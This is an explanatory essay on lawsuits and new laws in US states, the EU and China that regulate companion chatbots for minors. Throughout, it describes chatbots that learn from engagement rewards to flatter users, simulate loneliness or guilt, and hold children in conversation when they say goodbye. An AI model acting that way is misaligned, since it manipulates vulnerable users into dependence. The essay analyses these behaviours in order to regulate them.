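On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harms when it filed against Character.AI (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company's characters were designed to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta had just settled (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

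The FTC's inquiry could reveal more than any of these cases about what companion chatbots are trained to increase. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings yet.

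### Did lawsuits move the companies first?

The dates support a modest version of this claim. Character.AI announced its ban and OpenAI announced its parental controls before the first American laws written for companion chatbots took effect. OpenAI responded on the day the Raines sued, which is hard to explain without the lawsuit or the news coverage of it.

The evidence that lawsuits drove the change is weaker for Character.AI. The company announced its ban on children talking to its chatbots a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only two weeks after California's governor signed a companion chatbot law. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the same week. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers as well as lawsuits. Companies can respond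 to a law they expect, as they did when they changed their settings just before Britain's Children's Code took effect.

Commercial reasons may have mattered too. By the states' figures, minors hold about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts. A company with heavy losses might give up those accounts to reduce its legal risk and protect its reputation. Garcia told reporters she did not think the company had acted "just because they're good corporate citizens", according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. Her comment suggests self-interest, which could include any of these motives.

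These explanations also overlap. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate the month before the ban, and senators and journalists knew her son's story because of her lawsuit. The litigation probably mattered as much by creating publicity and political pressure as by threatening damages. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare what companion apps that had been sued and those that had not did for minors in late 2025, since all of them faced the same bills and much of the same publicity.

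Changes made under this kind of pressure are easy to reverse. Seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Character.AI's buyer has promised to maintain the company's safety standards, but it could lift the ban on teenage chat unless a law, a settlement or the terms of the sale forbid that.

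## Laws written for companion chatbots

In most American states, Character.AI's buyer could reopen the app's chat to teenagers without breaking any law written for chatbots. The states that have such laws mostly let teenagers use chatbots but regulate how the chatbots interact with them.

Most of the laws for companion chatbots restrict only the chatbot's replies. A chatbot rewarded for return visits may learn to write "Please stay, I'll be lonely," or an equally effective line, even if the company never instructs it to. China's rules come closest to regulating the objective because they also forbid companies to make dependence a goal of the service.

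### Twelve state laws

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by the start of September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten, all but New York's first law and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. These usually include reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for continued use, along with parental controls.

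The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover and how much a company has to know about a user's age. Most apply to chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, but five states' laws cover almost any software that simulates human conversation. Duties to minors usually begin when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado goes further by requiring companies to estimate users' ages.

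Connecticut's law has the most unusual test. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model can produce almost any sentence if a user tries hard enough, so a strict reading would come close to banning companion chatbots for minors.

A company can meet the two duties that all twelve states share without changing how it trains its chatbot. The chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and give out a hotline number while still being tuned for return visits.

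New York and California were the first to pass such laws, and both passed tougher ones in autumn 2026. New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires little more than the shared duties, and its penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

### California's disclosures and breaks

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fit this definition even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

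Some of the duties protect adults too. A company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

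A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never see SB 243's three-hour reminder. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced use, so this reminder probably reduces it even less. SB 243 also has no rule against emotional manipulation, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It also requires risk assessments, independent audits and reasonable measures against harmful behaviour (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

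An audit could reveal what a company trains its chatbot to increase if the auditor examines reward signals and launch decisions as well as replies. The risk assessments may face the same free speech objections that defeated the assessments in California's design code. California could answer that a chatbot company would be assessing its own product's replies rather than other people's posts. That would address the concern about censoring users, but companies could still object that the assessments compel them to express opinions.

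### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's HB 2225 became law on 24 March 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of the text, requires a disclosure to all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour if the user is a minor.

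If a company knows that a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". The bill describes these as techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
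- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- replies designed to isolate the user from family and friends or make them rely only on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
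- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

Three of the examples use the word "designed", which doesn't fit learned behaviour well. If a chatbot learned from users' ratings to praise them excessively, the company could say that nobody designed the praise. The state could reply that the company designed the reward that produced it. The example about loneliness avoids this argument because it describes only what the chatbot does and when.

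Washington enforces the law through its Consumer Protection Act, and individuals can sue too. LexBlog reports that they can't collect statutory damages, the fixed sums that California offers. The Act also generally requires them to show an injury to their business or property. A family might therefore have to sue over subscription fees rather than their child's dependence on the chatbot, which would leave most of the serious cases to the attorney general.

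### New York's unsafe features

New York's S9051B is the strictest of the American laws. Both chambers passed it in early June 2026, unanimously in the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, giving companies about nine weeks to prepare before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

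The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes a homework tutor that can also chat about other subjects. The exemptions for customer service and for research or technical help apply only to chatbots that can't go beyond those purposes, though companies can use any system internally.

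The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some concern sexual material, suicide, or encouraging a child to keep secrets, but about half concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the minor's feelings. The law also bars it from using personal information the minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.

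One of the twelve mentions optimization, and it covers replies that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company can therefore still optimize for engagement within the guardrails it writes, and weaker guardrails leave it more room to do so.

New York's age rule affects adults because a company may offer the listed features only to users it has determined, by an acceptable method, not to be minors. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Companies must offer at least two methods, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. An adult who refuses every method gets the child's version.

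Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An earlier version let individuals sue for punitive damages, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. This could matter more than the fines, because changing a model's rewards does not erase what it has already learned. However, the remedy might not cover a model that became clingy from lawfully obtained data.

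The law has some awkward results, and Brinsa cites two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the remark could count as encouragement or as banned flattery. A child who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday might get no warning, because the chatbot isn't allowed to use Monday's information. A safety exception like the one in the European proposal would solve the second problem.

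### The EU KIDS Act

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, though its AI Act, Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply to them (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, for the European Parliament's research service). The European Commission proposed such rules on 17 September 2026 as part of the EU KIDS Act. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on them, so companies have no start date to prepare for.

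According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Companies would also have to assess risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

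The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would bar social networks and games from switching on a built-in chatbot automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it. But its minimum age of 15 for opening an account on one's own would apply to certain social networks and video platforms.

According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The text of the EU Kids Act is narrower and would allow a friendly chatbot as long as its friendliness was unlikely to make children dependent.

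Roeingh objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly address model training, where such behaviour can originate. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the proposal covers "system behaviors" however they arose, and a regulator would not need to prove that anyone intended them. A company whose chatbot had learned to be clingy would have to change the training or stop the behaviour some other way.

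Predicting dependence before a product's release is harder. Kirk and colleagues needed a four-week trial to measure how a chatbot's warmth affected adults' attachment. A company could run a similar trial with adults, but it could hardly test a chatbot on children if it suspected the chatbot caused dependence. It would have to extrapolate from adults, or from short conversations with simulated children.

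### China's ban on dependence as a goal

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described their purpose as curbing emotional dependency on companion bots. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public. They exempt work assistants, customer service and educational tools unless these also offer such interaction, so their scope is much narrower than New York's.

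Article 10 of the final text bars companies from making it an aim of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction and dependence, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The ban protects adults as well as children. The draft contained a similar ban, heise's *China* reported.

A Chinese company that rewarded its chatbot for replies that make users say they can't live without it would break Article 10, even if nobody had yet become dependent. But a company that rewarded its chatbot for bringing users back after 30 days could say its goal was a popular product. It could also choose a reward that sounds harmless, like the one that improved retention most in Chai's experiment.

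Article 8 partly closes this gap by forbidding pandering to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. The rule depends on the effect on users, so a company can't escape it by describing its goal differently, but a regulator would have to show that the effect occurred.

Several other rules restrict features:

- Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and under-14s need a parent's consent for other human-like services.
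- A reminder must appear after every two hours of continuous use, and a warning when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it.
- Companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations.

Chinese regulators have better access to evidence than most of their counterparts. A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how long people use the service. Regulators can inspect the company if it fails to do the assessment properly. The assessment isn't expressly required to cover reward signals, though companies must also have a system for auditing their algorithms.

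The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed, though regulators can also shut a service down. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the definitions as imprecise and want the rules to distinguish between direct and indirect service providers. That distinction matters for what a chatbot optimizes, because the company that runs an app may not have trained its model.

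### One goodbye under five texts

A 15-year-old tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. Each of the five texts treats three of the chatbot's possible replies differently.

| | "Please stay, I'll be lonely" | "I loved our chat. Tell me about your match tomorrow!" | "Before you go, there's one more thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Washington | Listed | Possibly listed, as a prompt to return | Not listed |
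| New York | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| EU proposal | Forbidden if likely to create dependence | Same test | Same test |
| China | Forbidden if she has asked to leave | Probably allowed | Forbidden if she has asked to leave |

California's newer law, SB 1119, may add a restriction through its duty to take reasonable measures.

Washington's attorney general would have to prove that the company knew the user was a minor or aimed the chatbot at minors, and that it had not taken reasonable measures. The state would not have to prove that the company wanted to manipulate her. One bad reply that got past a good filter would probably not be enough to prove a violation. A company might also argue that the reply must have started or prolonged an emotional relationship, since the law's definition includes this effect.

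New York's law requires no proof of intent or effect. The chatbot claimed a human emotion and made an emotional appeal, and the law applies to a feature that does so "at any point" in an interaction. The company's best defence would be that it used an acceptable age check and had no actual knowledge that she was a minor.

Under the EU proposal, a regulator probably wouldn't decide a case on one sentence. It would look at whether the chatbot regularly behaves this way and whether that behaviour is likely to make children dependent. China's exit rule doesn't require such evidence, but it applies only if "I'm going to bed" counts as a request to leave. If the chatbot is playing her boyfriend, the company isn't allowed to offer her that service.

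New York probably forbids the warm reply in the middle because the chatbot says it loved something, even though that reply lets her leave. It probably allows the last reply, which is colder, although a very similar line kept adults chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

Even a company that isn't trying to evade the law could end up with a chatbot that keeps a user talking when she wants to go to bed. Suppose its reward model predicts a 0.60 probability that she will answer "Please stay, I'll be lonely", 0.55 for "Before you go, there's one more thing", and 0.10 for "Sleep well!" After Washington's law takes effect, the company filters out the first reply, and the software sends the second. The filter lowers the predicted chance that she stays up to answer by only 0.05. For the software to send "Sleep well!" instead, the company would have to stop choosing replies by whether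 she answers them.

China's exit rule handles this case best because it doesn't depend on the wording. But it covers only the end of a conversation, and a chatbot could create attachment in the two hours before that.

### Are these terms clearer than "materially detrimental"?

The Ninth Circuit rejected "materially detrimental" in California's design code because the phrase set no threshold for harm and could make a company liable for its effect on a single child. Washington is in the same circuit, so its federal courts must follow that reasoning.

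Most of Washington's examples should survive a vagueness challenge. An engineer can check whether a chatbot claims to be lonely when a user says goodbye, so that example is closer to "addictive feed", the term the Ninth Circuit accepted. "Excessive praise" is less clear, and "similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence" doesn't define the threshold any better than the design code did. A court could block those phrases and keep the rest.

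"Manipulative engagement" would be vague on its own, but the examples and the reference to emotional relationships make it somewhat more specific. The duty to take only reasonable measures also helps with the court's worry about the single child, because a company doesn't have to guarantee that no child ever gets a bad reply.

New York's list mostly names specific chatbot behaviors, but the law doesn't define "flattery" or set a threshold for it. Its definition of deception includes replies that tend to deceive "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company would have to design for the most gullible child. California's new design code instead refers to "a reasonable child". New York is in a different federal appeals circuit from California, and its judges may be more or less strict.

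The EU's term, "emotional dependencies", is the closest to "materially detrimental". A child who talks to a chatbot every evening might be dependent on it or just like it, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal would not face an American vagueness challenge, and guidelines could add detail later. Until then, companies would have much the same difficulty as they have with the Digital Services Act.

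Precise rules face another legal problem in the United States. A rule against saying "I'll be lonely" is clear because it specifies what the chatbot may not say, but courts are most suspicious of rules that restrict speech by its content. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on like counts for this reason. A rule requiring a chatbot to stop when the user asks to leave avoids both problems, because it is clear and applies regardless of what the chatbot was going to say.

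### Listing techniques or imposing a general duty

Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told Washington legislators that their list of techniques left out the most powerful one, a chatbot calling itself "I". In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he also argued that a notice every three hours could not counteract it. He offered no measurements for the claim about "I", but the example illustrates that any list will omit something. Washington's drafters tried to address this problem by making the list open-ended, and New York's let the attorney general add features by regulation.

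A general duty of care would also cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet, including those that a chatbot learns in training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes such a duty for the whole United States. Companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. They would also have to test for such harm and publish the results.

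The advocacy group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary safeguards whenever they become inconvenient, and have a commercial reason to do so. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A duty of care would let a court ask whether training a chatbot for that purpose was reasonable when the user was 13, whereas a law that listed specific requirements would help only if one of them covered unprompted messages.

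Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) presents a more theoretical argument by Hong Wu of Oxford. Wu argues that EU law protects people either by giving them rights or by regulating products, and that neither method suits harm that develops within a relationship. A user who was in no danger on the first day may be vulnerable by the hundredth, even though the product is the same and the user has consented to everything. Wu proposes a "relational" duty of care that begins when a user is in serious need. It would be weaker than a doctor's duty, and courts and regulators would use it to interpret existing law.

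Wu's duty would protect adults, whom most of the chatbot laws protect only through disclosures and crisis protocols. It would fall mainly on the company that operates the app, which knows its users best but may rent its model from another company that chose the training rewards. The operator could still change the prompts, the memory and the measures it uses to choose between versions. But if training had made the underlying model clingy, the operator would need the developer's help, so the duty would have to cover the developer too. Wu's idea of dividing the duty into layers would allow this.

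A general duty would have the same main weakness as the one in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, since a company might satisfy it by adding a reminder. Combining the duty with bans on a few techniques that anyone can test for, such as ignoring a goodbye, would avoid some of this. The duty could then cover the chatbot's training.

Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, argues that changing companies' business models requires strong privacy law and large penalties for injuring children.

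### Objections

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says she thinks legislators are copying rules that already failed for social media. She opposes age checks for all users, time limits, and laws based on the idea of online addiction, and warns legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". She prefers parental controls, a setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage, and narrow rules on dangers such as conversations about suicide.

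Ambrose is right that some of the copying from social media is lazy. Break reminders did little on TikTok, and there is no obvious reason they would do more in a chatbot. But parental controls also come from social media, where few families use them. Her objection to blaming sycophancy is weaker still, because training on users' preferences tends to produce flattery, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

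Free speech is a more serious obstacle. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told reporters that New York's law was deeply flawed and that its vague language raised First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The group also warned that companies might have to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The ban on personal opinions is the easiest part to challenge. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot which of two novels is better would get a summary of critics' views instead of the chatbot's own.

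States can reply by citing the preliminary ruling in Garcia's case, which declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. They can also argue that "I'll be lonely" is a misleading statement a company's chatbot makes to keep a customer, and the First Amendment gives misleading commercial speech little protection. That argument is strong for rules against simulated loneliness and guilt, but it doesn't justify banning a chatbot's opinions about novels.

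Some people would also lose support they value. IAPP observes that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Washington's legislators acknowledged in their bill that companion chatbots may offer accessible emotional support. A teenager with nobody else to talk to may be better off with a chatbot that asks how she is feeling, but New York's law forbids that question unless she raises the subject.

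Trials of companion chatbots can't rule this out, but the objection applies much more to some rules than others. A lonely teenager loses very little if the chatbot can't beg her to stay or tell her to keep secrets from her parents, but she loses more if it can't remember yesterday's conversation. New York's broad ban on memory and unprompted questions is therefore harder to defend than Washington's narrower list, especially since the ban also affects adults who won't prove their age.

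The computer industry's trade association, CCIA (2026), wanted New York to protect only children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research needs wider access than a 7-year-old playing games. The legislature kept the limit at 18. Different rules for different ages would make sense, but a cut-off at 13 would have excluded Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

### Congress, the courts and the first evidence

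The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban AI companions for minors. Its original findings describe protecting children from unaccountable human-like chatbots as "a compelling governmental interest". Courts use that phrase in strict scrutiny, so the bill's drafters evidently expected a free speech challenge.

The CHATBOT Act, which US Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies on parents, who could set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes it, mainly for the reason in the title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, combines parental settings with safety by design and independent audits. It would also ban targeting ads at children and selling their data.

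Of the three, the SAFE KIDS Act is the most likely to reveal what a chatbot is trained to optimize, because an auditor could examine the training. None appears to have become law. At the end of November, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

Companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, and Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law to override them. But the order exempted child safety laws from the proposed override, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling the gap Congress has left.

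No court seems to have ruled on any of the state chatbot laws. The most restrictive ones don't take effect until January 2027, and a company that objects to New York's law has little time to ask for an injunction before then.

Evidence about compliance is almost as scarce. SB 243 has been in force for eleven months, but companies don't have to send California their first annual reports until July 2027. The closest thing to a test came in October 2026, when Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the testers found that the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

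The result is worrying because SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for this situation. It doesn't prove a violation, since the law may not cover ChatGPT and the testers were rating the product, not checking its compliance. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the debate because it helped write New York's bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

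The annual reports will cover only how often a company referred users to crisis services and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal users. They won't include time spent, return visits or anything about training. The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. A company that reports 5,000 may have more users in distress than one that reports 500, or it may just be better at noticing them.
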